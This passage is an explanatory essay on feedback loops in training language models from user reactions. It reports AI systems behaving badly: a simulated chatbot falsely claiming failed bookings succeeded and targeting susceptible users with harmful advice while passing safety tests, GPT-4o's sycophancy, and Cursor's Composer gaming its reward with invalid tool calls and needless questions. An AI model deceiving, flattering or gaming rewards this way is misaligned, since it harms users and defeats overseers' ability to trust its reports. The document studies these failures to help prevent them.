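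The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already been through safety training, but harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds. In the booking task, the chatbot claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, carried on as if nothing had happened, or tried to talk users out of the trip. In the advice task, it left out the risks, and many more users did the harmful thing. Google's Gemma 2 models, at sizes up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

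The behaviour did not require a long horizon, because the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Flattery earned a good rating immediately, whereas in the recommender simulations users' preferences had to shift first. Williams and colleagues therefore call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to users. The advice task comes closest to rewarding a change in the user, because the chatbot gains by altering what the person does before the next rating. But the researchers wrote the good experience into the simulation, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

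### When only 2% of users are susceptible

Many real users would object to a therapist who encouraged them to steal, so Williams and colleagues divided the users in the therapy task into a susceptible group, who rewarded harmful encouragement, and a larger group, who did not. The chatbot could read notes about each user, written as if from earlier conversations. The notes described susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

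Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while responding appropriately to the vast majority. Some invented ratings show why this pays:

| Type of user | Rating for a harmful reply | Rating for a responsible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible (2%) | 9 | 5 |
| Other (98%) | 2 | 8 |

A chatbot that always replies responsibly averages 7.94, and one that always replies harmfully averages 2.14. One that tells the two groups apart and gives each the reply that scores higher averages 8.02. That is only about 1% more than always replying responsibly, but training can find this gain because a different reply scores higher in each group.

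Selecting the best-rated conversations can also magnify a small group's influence. If the top sixteenth were chosen from all users' conversations pooled, and the susceptible 2% gave the highest ratings, they would supply almost a third of the examples labelled good.

The chatbot also learned to target susceptible users when the notes didn't describe them as gullible. In another experiment, with equal numbers of susceptible and other users, the notes differed only in whether the person seemed to like red or blue. The chatbot learned to target the susceptible group, marked by red, faster than when the notes described gullibility. When the researchers removed the notes and gave both groups identical opening messages, only the rest of the conversation could distinguish them. The chatbot then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others. These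 rates come from the evenly mixed population, so they don't describe the 2% case.

Targeting a rare group should be harder when the clues are weak. With the invented ratings, a harmful reply gets a higher rating on average only if the chance that the user is susceptible exceeds 60%. If 2% of users are susceptible, a clue would have to be about 74 times as common among them as among everyone else to raise the chance that far. The notes in the simulation were designed to be nearly that informative. Real clues are usually weaker, although an assistant that remembers months of conversations could combine many of them.

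### Remedies that helped less than expected

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into every round. Even when it made up 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy task. But it improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

The researchers then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions of the filter consistently worked best. In the therapy and political tasks, the filter caught most of the seriously harmful replies, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to discourage people from booking. The filter missed this even though its input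 included the failed tool call and its instructions classed hiding errors from the user as deception.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training on the simulated ratings. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot's scores matched the original's. A general test is unlikely to include the clues that set off the harmful replies, so the developer would have to test the chatbot on conversations like those in its training data. The chatbot's written reasoning didn't reliably expose the problem either. When the researchers asked it to reason before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

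The study used simulated users, so it can't show how often real people reward such replies. Its 2024 models are also small by current standards. A concurrent study by Jiaxin Wen and co-authors found that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead real evaluators about whether an answer is correct. Later evidence comes from a commercial chatbot and experiments in which people talked to sycophantic assistants.

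### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained what had happened in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, and in more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May.

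In this kind of training, the model replies to prompts, several reward signals score the replies, and higher-scoring replies become more likely. The signals measure such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

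An invented example shows how harmless changes can combine this way. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, while user approval scores the frank reply at 0.5 and the flattering one at 0.9.

| Weight on user approval | Score of frank reply | Score of flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| 35% | 0.695 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

If the weight on approval starts at 20% and two changes would each add 15 points, either change alone would still leave the frank reply with the higher score. Making both would raise the weight to 50% and give the flattering reply the higher score, so training would begin to favour it.

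OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on prepared prompts, generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to launch specifically tracked sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI chose not to hold back the update because of the testers' impressions alone, and launched it.

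The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use. The new reward had trained the model to earn better ratings, so a flattering model would do well in both training and testing. The expert testers provided a more independent check because they judged replies against OpenAI's written principles.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. That night it tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

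The company then changed its release process, committing to add tests for sycophancy and to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try certain versions before release, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

In the first account, OpenAI also promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. This could discourage replies that people like today but regret next month. It might still leave an incentive to change people, because in the recommender simulations a longer horizon made changing users' preferences worthwhile. The effect depends largely on whether the company measures satisfaction by asking people to look back on the advice or by checking whether they still use ChatGPT.

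### One turn of the loop

The April update completed most of one cycle of a feedback loop. People rated ChatGPT's replies, OpenAI used such ratings to train a new version, and that version changed the replies people received. The cycle would have been complete if OpenAI had then trained the next version on people's ratings of this one. Neither account reports that this happened, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

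This was a batch update rather than online learning. OpenAI prepared one new version, tested it and decided to release it, as it had with major updates to GPT-4o over the previous year. Cursor retrains its coding assistant every few hours, which leaves people much less time to notice a change between versions. If OpenAI had kept retraining ChatGPT on users' approval at that pace, good ratings for flattering replies could have made each new version more flattering than the last.

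The accounts are good evidence that OpenAI used approval data as a reward and released a more sycophantic model, but weaker evidence that the approval data caused the sycophancy. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment, several other changes happened at the same time, and neither account includes a comparison with the same update trained without the new reward. The accounts also don't cover whether users' judgments or preferences changed during those few days.

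### Chai's reward for keeping people talking

Two years earlier, Chai Research had trained a model on a signal much closer to watch time. Its app lets people chat with characters designed as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) states the company's goal, which was to make people talk for longer and come back more often.

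The engineers started with a chatbot based on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which they had trained further on novels and other literature. They then trained a smaller model to score its replies. The training labels came from users' behaviour, such as whether they sent more messages after a reply or asked the chatbot to try again. For each message, the chatbot wrote four possible replies and the app showed the one with the highest score.

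The arrangement works like a video recommender, with one model proposing candidates and another ranking them. The chatbot's own weights stayed the same throughout. Irvine and colleagues tested three scoring models on separate groups of new users for 30 days, alongside a group whose chatbot had no scoring model:

| What the scoring model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention on day 30 |
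|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These changes are relative, so if 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30.3% increase would bring the figure to about 13%. The retention estimates have margins of about 4.5 points, so the gap between the last two rows could be due to chance. The draft has placeholders for some results, but not for the figures in the table.

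The scoring model that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention. A reply can keep someone typing because it is interesting or because it is confusing or provocative, and a count of messages doesn't show which. Predicting retries improved retention more, perhaps because it steered the app away from replies people disliked.

Star ratings were a weak signal. Users gave about 84% of rated replies the top score of four stars, and a scoring model trained to predict four-star ratings did not clearly increase conversation length. Models trained to avoid lower ratings increased it by about 9% or 10%. A company that trains on explicit approval may therefore learn more from the few replies that get lower ratings than from the many that get the top score.

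Irvine and colleagues proposed a "data fly-wheel" as future work, in which the latest conversations would train the chatbot and the scoring model in turn. That would extend the loop to the chatbot's weights. It would also expose training to user-base shift, because people who disliked the chatbot's style would leave and stop supplying data.

Irvine and colleagues didn't measure whether longer conversations were good for users. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 press report about a man who died by suicide after talking with a chatbot on Chai's platform. They suggest that engagement training could have produced replies like those in the published screenshots, but they don't show that it did.

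### Do real people reward sycophancy?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 participants, on how people respond to sycophancy. In two, people imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-round conversation with an assistant that did one or the other.

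Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality across the experiments. In the live conversations, people who had used the sycophantic assistant were also more willing to ask it about similar problems again, by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale, or about 13%. They also trusted it more. This supports the concern that approval data reward sycophancy, although participants only reported their intentions, and the researchers didn't track whether they came back.

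*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) found a less one-sided preference when people could choose between assistants. Each of 500 participants talked briefly with a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one and one that challenged their views, without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic assistant, and these participants tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

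A company that trained one model to please as many of these people as possible would choose the sycophantic style and disappoint the other 45%. A personalized model could give each person the style they prefer, but it would then agree most with the people who most enjoy agreement, and they may not be the people who benefit from it.

### Do users change in response?

In the live conversations, Cheng and colleagues found that people who had talked with the sycophantic assistant felt more strongly that they were in the right than those who had talked with the critical one, by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologize or take other steps to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Telling people that a reply came from an AI rather than a person made them trust it less but didn't reduce the reply's effect on their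 judgment.

These differences may arise partly because the critical assistant changed people's minds in the other direction. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group because they found that people often took neutral replies as agreement. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues did use a neutral assistant, which presented several perspectives without taking a side. A single conversation with the sycophantic assistant didn't make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. The two teams asked different questions, so the results don't directly conflict, but the choice of comparison matters.

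Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some discussed personal matters with the same type of assistant every other day, while a control group used no assistant. The table compares the sycophantic group with the neutral one. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. At a d of 0.2, a random member of the group with the higher average would outscore a random member of the other group about 56% of the time.

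| Outcome after using the sycophantic assistant | Cohen's d |
|---|---|
| Smaller gap between willingness to seek advice from the AI and from close friends and family | 0.19 |
| Lower satisfaction with real-life social interactions | 0.20 |
| Time spent with other people | No significant effect (−0.03) |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant effect (−0.08) |
| Intellectual humility | No significant effect (0.01) |

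The changes are small and concern how people felt about their relationships rather than how much time they spent with others. The shift towards seeking advice from the AI appeared early and lasted all three weeks. Satisfaction with social interactions was an exploratory measure, so that finding needs another test.

Training would reward these changes only if people also approved of the assistant more as they changed. One result suggests this may happen. People felt more understood by the assistant as the weeks went on, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic assistant than with the neutral one. The assistants kept no memory of earlier conversations, so better knowledge of the person can't explain the increase. But other responses, such as how good people felt afterwards, stayed flat or fell slightly, so it isn't clear that the assistant would have received more thumbs-up ratings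 over time.

A small addition to the three-week study could test this. At the start and the end, the researchers could show all participants the same frank and flattering replies and ask for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each. If the sycophantic group's approval of the flattering replies rose more than the neutral group's, using the assistant would have changed the ratings that a later version trains on. A developer that optimized approval over several weeks would then reward that change.

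## A coding assistant retrained every few hours: Cursor's Composer

If a programmer keeps a piece of code and builds on it, that is better evidence that the code was useful than a thumbs-up, which records an opinion of the reply. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains two of its models on what programmers do with the models' output. Tab suggests the next change as someone types. Composer takes a written request, then reads files, runs commands and edits the code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains how Cursor updates Composer from live use as often as every five hours.

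### From use to a new version in five hours

Each cycle starts with Cursor's users working with the current checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights. The editor records how they respond, and Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) from these sessions. Cursor converts the responses into rewards, calculates how to adjust all the model's weights, and runs the new checkpoint through tests that include CursorBench, its own set of coding tasks. If the tests show no serious decline, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and starts again. Monolith sends out updates faster, within minutes, but they mostly change the embeddings of recently active users and items.

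Composer also goes through conventional training first. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pretraining followed by large-scale reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions. A programmer is much harder to simulate than a computer. The model can also sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one and behaves differently in production, according to Federico Cassano of Cursor in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. Training on live use avoids both problems because the programmers and their environments are real.

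### Why the data have to be fresh

Cursor developed the method on Tab, which handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) illustrates it with a simple reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, or p − 0.25. The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Tab's real reward is more complicated and also depends on the length of the suggestion.

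To find out how to change the weights, Cursor uses the policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s, θ)]

In this formula, s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action, R is the reward and π is the probability that a model with weights θ would take action a in state s. J is the average reward, and ∇ gives the direction in which a quantity rises fastest as the weights change. Each recorded action pushes the weights to make that action more likely if its reward was positive and less likely if it was negative. The average of these pushes is correct only if actions appear in the data as often as the current model would choose them, so Cursor needs on-policy data.

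After one update, the old data no longer meet this condition. Engineers could reweight them, as Microsoft and YouTube did, but long replies make the weights extreme. If a new model gives every token of a 1,000-token reply a probability 1% higher than the old model did, the weight for the whole reply is about 21,000.

Engineers also can't tell from old data when a change has gone far enough. Suppose Composer's edits are too long and users reward shorter ones. If engineers keep updating the model on the same batch of responses, its edits may keep shrinking after they are already too short, because the batch contains no reactions to edits that short. Jackson and colleagues cite this kind of over-optimization as a reason to keep the data fully or almost fully on-policy. For Tab, releasing a checkpoint and collecting the next batch took 1.5 to 2 hours.

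Fresh data don't remove the feedback loop. The formula averages over the states of users' code as if the model had no effect on them, but accepted suggestions become part of that code, so the states depend partly on earlier versions of Tab. An update based on this formula gives the model no credit for such effects, so Tab's training, as Jain describes it, is myopic. For example, a suggestion that made someone more willing to accept suggestions next month would get no extra reward for that effect.

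The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase and the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before. For example, if the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 250, the new one would make 790 and users would accept about 253. Rejections would fall from 750 to about 537, so the main gain would be fewer interruptions.

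Withholding suggestions brings back the exposure effect. If the model stops making a certain kind of suggestion after a run of bad luck, only an occasional random suggestion of that kind can reveal the mistake.

### The live test of Composer 1.5

Jackson and colleagues report three results from an A/B test of Composer 1.5, an earlier version of the model:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
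| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (the delay before a response) | −10.3% |

If these changes are relative and 80% of edits had previously stayed in the code, the new figure would be about 81.8%. Cursor doesn't give the starting rates, the number of users, the length of the test or the margins of error, and no outside group has checked the results. The results are still reasonable evidence that live training can modestly improve the measures the company chose.

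The first two measures also look similar to the signals Cursor trains on, so the test has the same weakness as OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update. An edit can stay in the code because it works, but also because nobody read it closely or the programmer abandoned the project.

### Invalid tool calls that escaped a bad score

Composer opens files and runs commands by writing tool calls, which are instructions that the editor carries out. Cursor originally dropped examples with invalid calls from training. Composer therefore never received a negative reward for an invalid call, and it learned to produce them on tasks it was likely to fail.

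Dropping an example has the same effect on the update as giving it a reward of zero. Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns −1. If Composer completes a task 90% of the time, a real attempt earns 0.8 on average, which is better than the zero for an invalid call. If it completes a task only 20% of the time, a real attempt earns −0.6 on average, so an invalid call is better. Training would therefore make invalid calls more common only on the hard tasks.

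If half of all tasks were easy and half were hard, the success rate in the training data would rise from 55% to 90% as the hard tasks dropped out, but the assistant would no longer make a real attempt at half of the users' tasks. Cursor fixed the problem by including invalid calls as negative examples.

### Questions instead of edits

Composer's reward also depended partly on the edits it made. It learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but Jackson and colleagues say a quirk of the reward meant the incentive to ask never reversed. They caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward; otherwise, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply.

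Cursor doesn't publish either version of the reward, but a small calculation shows how such a problem can arise. Suppose a good edit earns 1, a bad edit earns −1 and a question earns 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being good earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so asking a question is better, even if the user's answer adds nothing. There is also no penalty for asking another question after that.

One possible correction is to charge 0.3 for a question and add the reward for the edit that follows it:

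| Request | Chance of a good edit, before and after asking | Reward for editing now | Original reward for asking | Corrected reward for asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and clear | 90%, 90% | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ambiguous | 40%, 80% | −0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Hard but clear | 40%, 40% | −0.2 | 0 | −0.5 |

The model scores highest under the original reward by asking about both the ambiguous request and the hard one, but with the correction it asks only when the answer would help.

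Avoiding risky edits could also raise one of the measures in Cursor's A/B test, the share of edits that stay in the code. Suppose Composer makes 60 easy edits and 40 hard ones, and 95% of the easy edits and 60% of the hard ones stay, or 81% overall. If it asks questions instead of making 20 of the hard edits, the share rises to about 86%, although none of its edits has improved. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether the A/B test took place before or after they changed the reward.

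Composer's invalid calls and questions both affected which of its actions got a score. Its training rewarded actions that avoided a score, whereas a lender doesn't profit from learning nothing about the applicants it rejects.

Neither failure is evidence that users changed. Programmers could want the same code as before while the model learned to attempt less of it. The training rewarded Composer for changing its own data, which it could do without influencing anyone's preferences.

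### Do real users make reward hacking harder?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training than in simulation, but also easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score. Real users need working code and will object if they don't get it, so each attempted hack is in effect a bug report. The engineers add that raising the reward must improve the model if the reward captures what users want. That is correct, but reward hacking is a problem precisely when the reward fails to capture what users want.

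Their own examples support the narrower claim that real users can help engineers correct a failure when users spot it quickly and react in a way the editor records. A programmer who asked for an edit and got a pointless question will usually do both. Users probably disliked the broken calls and unnecessary questions, but engineers still had to notice the behaviour and change the rules, because the training process ignored the broken calls and didn't penalise the questions.

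Many faults in code are harder to see. Suppose a careful edit works 90% of the time and its failures are obvious, while a hasty edit works 70% of the time but users notice only a fifth of its failures within an hour. After that hour, the careful edit appears to have worked 90% of the time and the hasty one 94%. A reward based on this feedback would favour the hasty edit. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, but a security flaw may go unnoticed for months.

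Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent as Composer takes on longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues think the feedback will also be clearer, because users will judge a finished result rather than a single edit. This seems right when the result is easy to test. But a user who returns to several hours of Composer's work has more code to check, and may check only that it runs.

Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organizations. If programmers at one company rarely review code, a version trained on their responses could learn that its code only has to look finished. The simulated chatbot similarly learned to behave differently with susceptible users.

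Tencent's engineers also rely on programmers to correct a model's mistakes, but they train on the corrected code itself. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a code-completion system that waits until a programmer has finished working on a section, then extracts the code left there. Another language model trims that code to the length of a useful suggestion, and the completion model is trained to produce the trimmed version. Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted inside Tencent's cloud division rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The engineers were improving several parts of the system during that time, and they report no simultaneous control group for these monthly figures.

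Training on finished code gives the model no reason to avoid being scored, but it doesn't remove the feedback loop. If a programmer accepts a flawed suggestion and moves on, the flaw becomes part of the next training target. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that finished code may contain quick fixes rather than the best solution. A model can also become too cautious even when no reward encourages it. Too many examples with no code to add taught their model to stay silent, so they used one such example for every ten others.

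### When users thank a model for failing

In *Learning through Discernment* (November 2026), Kongsilp tested what happens when the user's reaction is a poor guide to success. The 127 experiments used simulated users and language models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and some lasted a simulated year. Each model attempted 30 tasks a day and, in nearly all the experiments, trained at night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. The judge varied between experiments, and in some it was the model itself.

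In an online shop, a model that trained only on attempts known to have succeeded raised its score from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed near that level. Kongsilp then replaced the true outcomes with a judge that read users' reactions. Some users thanked the model for trying but left without buying, and the judge sometimes classified this as approval. After the first night, three of the five models had each trained on one to three of these failed attempts, and their scores fell to between 0 and 3.

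A stricter judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. It mistook only 1.0% of polite failures for successes, down from 15.8%. After two weeks, four of five models scored 53 to 60. But the judge accepted only about two attempts a day, and by day 60 those four models had fallen to between 9 and 22. Kongsilp doesn't know why they declined even though nearly all the attempts they learned from had succeeded.

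A customer-service test was closer to the case of hidden faults in code. Customers asked the model to change bookings or orders but couldn't see the database, so they often thanked it sincerely when it had made the wrong change. The judge correctly identified their gratitude, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. Over 30 days, the larger model's success rate across all test tasks fell from 23% to 4%.

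Misplaced thanks may not explain that whole decline, because the same model also fell to 13% when it trained only on real successes. With three runs of each kind, the gap between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. The gap was clearer on airline tasks, where models trained on real successes finished at 35% and those trained on customers' reactions averaged 2%.

These small models trained on only a few conversations a night, so one bad example could do a lot of damage. Cursor's batches contain billions of tokens, which would dilute an occasional mistake but not errors that lean in one direction. If users consistently approve of faults they can't see, collecting more of their responses will measure their approval more precisely without correcting the bias.

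### What else was learning from live use by late 2026

In August 2026, Cursor still said it was shipping an improved Composer checkpoint several times a day. A year earlier, Jain had called this approach unusual, writing that most other providers trained on fixed datasets or used paid labellers, and released a new model every few months. GitHub, for example, reports several major updates to the model behind its Copilot editing suggestions since launching it. Developers outside Cursor can also use the method by following RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, which gives open-source instructions for building a loop that trains on accepted and rejected code.

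Some research described as learning from users takes place entirely offline. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a model using messages from WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In about 27% of the messages, users tried again and gave feedback, while only 1.25% were praise. The researchers kept the users' messages but had a Llama model write new replies, so a complaint in the training data could follow a reply that the person complaining had never seen. The dataset was fixed, so the trained model had no effect on what users wrote next.

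Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, propose a training method that could run after every message. They show the model a user's follow-up and measure how it changes the probability of each token in the original reply. If a user asks for only a yes or no and the model adds an explanation, the user's objection makes the extra words less likely, and training lowers their probability in future replies. It could also teach sycophancy if a user objected to a correct answer and the objection made that answer less likely.

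Their main test used 14,000 logged conversations with older OpenAI models. They used simulated users to test continual adaptation to individuals, so neither experiment shows what happens when a deployed model and real people keep responding to each other.

Researchers at Microsoft did repeat the full cycle of deployment and training, but without people. For *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) had models play two text-based puzzle games and write down what they learned. They trained each model to play without its notes as it would with them, then used the improved model to collect more experience. Success rates rose over successive rounds. This was a feedback loop in which the model's data changed but the games' rules, and so their responses to a given move, stayed the same.

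Claims that a consumer chatbot already learns continuously from its users are harder to confirm. In February 2026, Elon Musk announced that Grok 4.2, from his company xAI, could learn rapidly, according to Basenor's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live*, an article on a retailer's blog. Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* later claimed that real-world use updated the model's capabilities every week. But it also describes a second beta, released two weeks after the first, with five targeted improvements. Engineers could produce such a release by fixing problems that users reported, without training on users' responses the way Cursor does.

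The company's statements are also less specific than the blog's. CBS News reported that after Grok posted antisemitic remarks in July 2025, xAI said X's millions of users helped it quickly find where training could be improved and update the model. This could mean only that users helped engineers find faults. In July 2026, Musk promised noticeable weekly improvements in the "Grok Build harness" with Grok 4.5, according to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Records 3-Day Slide*. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, and engineers can improve it without changing the model's weights.

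Data from Cursor's users appears to reach Grok. According to Basenor's *Grok V9-Medium (1.5T) Finishes Training, Release in 2-3 Weeks*, Musk said in May 2026 that supplementary training for the next Grok model included a significant volume of Cursor data. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that by July Musk's company, then operating as SpaceXAI, had bought Cursor and trained Grok 4.5 alongside the startup. Business Today's *SpaceXAI debuts Grok 4.6* describes that model as trained before its August release, using curated data, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in prepared environments.

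None of these statements confirms that the company updates Grok's weights every week using people's conversations. They don't rule it out either, since a developer can train on conversations without announcing it. On the available evidence, Grok's training looks less like Composer's five-hour loop than like the GPT-4o update, in which user feedback contributed to a release prepared in advance.

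## Which lessons carry over to conversational assistants

Most developers still prepare each new version of a chatbot in advance, but Composer, a language model, learns from live use every few hours, as recommenders have done for years. The differences between recommenders and assistants determine which lessons carry over.

| | Typical recommender | Conversational assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What it produces | A few items from a catalogue | A new reply, often hundreds of tokens long |
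| Feedback | A click, view or skip for almost every item | Usually none, sometimes a rating or a comment |
| Outside suppliers | Video makers, sellers, publishers, advertisers | None for the reply itself |
| Length of interaction | One response per item | A conversation in which each reply affects the next message |
| Update interval | Minutes to a day | About five hours for Composer, months for most others |
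| Tests before release | Old logs and live A/B tests | Prepared prompts, expert testers and live A/B tests |
| How users object | Skip, hide or leave | Say what was wrong |

A recommender can only show people what somebody has already made. If no clip on a video site encourages gambling, the site can't show a viewer one that does. An assistant can write the encouragement itself and fit it to what the user has said. A company can also inspect a clip before anyone watches it, but it can't read every assistant reply in advance. On the other hand, the model writes the assistant's replies, so a change to the model reaches users without waiting for outside creators to respond.

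Users rarely comment on those replies. *WildReward* (2026) reports that in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, about 82% of follow-up messages contain no explicit feedback and 17% are negative. Jin and colleagues also count clarifications as feedback, and their counts imply a share of about 36% of follow-ups. Much of this feedback comes from conversations that are going badly. After the fifth turn, users are trying again and giving feedback in 83% of their messages, although the average conversation lasts only 2.54 turns. A model trained on the feedback therefore learns disproportionately from long, difficult conversations.

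A written objection contains more information than a skip, because a user can tell an assistant that its answer is too long and the date is wrong, while a site has to guess why a viewer skipped a clip. But the feedback isn't always good. *WildReward* notes that users complain when a model correctly refuses a request. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), a strong model answered some WildChat requests twice, once with the user's feedback and once from scratch. An automatic judge preferred the version written with feedback less than half the time.

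Conversation length matters mainly because it affects what training can reward. If a developer scores each reply separately, training doesn't reward the model for influencing the user's next message. If the developer scores the whole conversation, or whether the user comes back, training can reward an early reply for making the user easier to please later.

A developer that retrains an assistant every few hours has less time to test each version and can't clearly compare behavior before and after a change, as with any recommender that updates quickly. An assistant is also harder to test because each new version writes replies that nobody has rated, whereas engineers can score a new recommender on an old log of items that users have already clicked or ignored. People or other models have to judge the assistant's replies, and they find only the faults they look for. OpenAI's launch tests for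 the April 2025 update didn't include one for sycophancy.

### Lessons that carry over unchanged

A conversation log depends on the assistant that produced it, just as a click log depends on the recommender. If an assistant always flatters, its log contains no evidence of how people would react to a challenge. That gap matters because about 45% of participants preferred a neutral or challenging assistant when Ibrahim and colleagues let them choose. An assistant's behaviour also depends on more than the model's weights. OpenAI tried to change ChatGPT's behaviour overnight by editing its system prompt, so a useful log would include the instructions and any stored memories along with the model version.

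The data also depend on who is using the assistant. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) studied about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot over six months of 2024, along with daily samples of conversations from all users. Across all users, simple look-ups fell from 62.4% of conversations to 49.2%, while requests to generate text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Individual users, however, barely changed their habits. Their messages became 6–10% more complex, while the corresponding changes across all users were about three times as large, mainly because new users behaved differently from earlier ones. A developer who compared April's log with September's could easily mistake this change in who was using the chatbot for people learning to use it for harder work. The study measured tasks and messages, so it can't rule out changes in users' opinions.

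Chatbots can also learn to avoid bad scores by acting in ways that aren't scored. Composer learned to make broken tool calls because Cursor left them out of training, and most chatbot replies get no explicit feedback. Suppose a developer scores praise as 1, a complaint as −1 and everything else as 0. In *WildReward*, about 1% of follow-ups are positive and 17% are negative, so the average score would be 0.01 − 0.17 = −0.16. A reply that draws no comment scores 0, which is better than average, so training could favour vague answers that leave users with nothing specific to correct. Treating silence as failure wouldn't solve the problem, because satisfied users often leave without comment too.

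Short A/B tests miss slow effects in both recommenders and assistants. In recommenders, they miss much of the response from creators and advertisers, while in assistants they are more likely to miss gradual changes in users, such as the growing sense of being understood that Ibrahim and colleagues observed over three weeks.

If two versions of an assistant train on the same conversations, they affect each other's results. Brennan and colleagues argue that an A/B test should include the loop between an algorithm and its own data but exclude the loop between the two algorithms. An assistant's developer could do this by training each version only on its own users' conversations. The two groups should be the same size, with everyone else left out of the comparison, so that neither version has more data. Another design switches all users back and forth between the versions, but one version's effects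 can carry over into the other's turn. This is a serious drawback if the assistant remembers past conversations or its users have changed.

A developer has to plan a holdout group in advance, because after everyone has used a continually updated assistant for a year, nobody is left to show how people would have behaved without the updates. A good comparison would give both groups unrelated improvements, including security fixes, which the holdout group would miss if it stayed on an old model. It would train only one group's model on users' responses, so any lasting difference between the groups would come from live training.

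Developers also need to plan which probabilities to log. A developer that keeps the old weights and settings can recalculate the probability of each token later, but not the probability of a random choice made by other software, such as which model or system prompt to use, unless that software recorded it.

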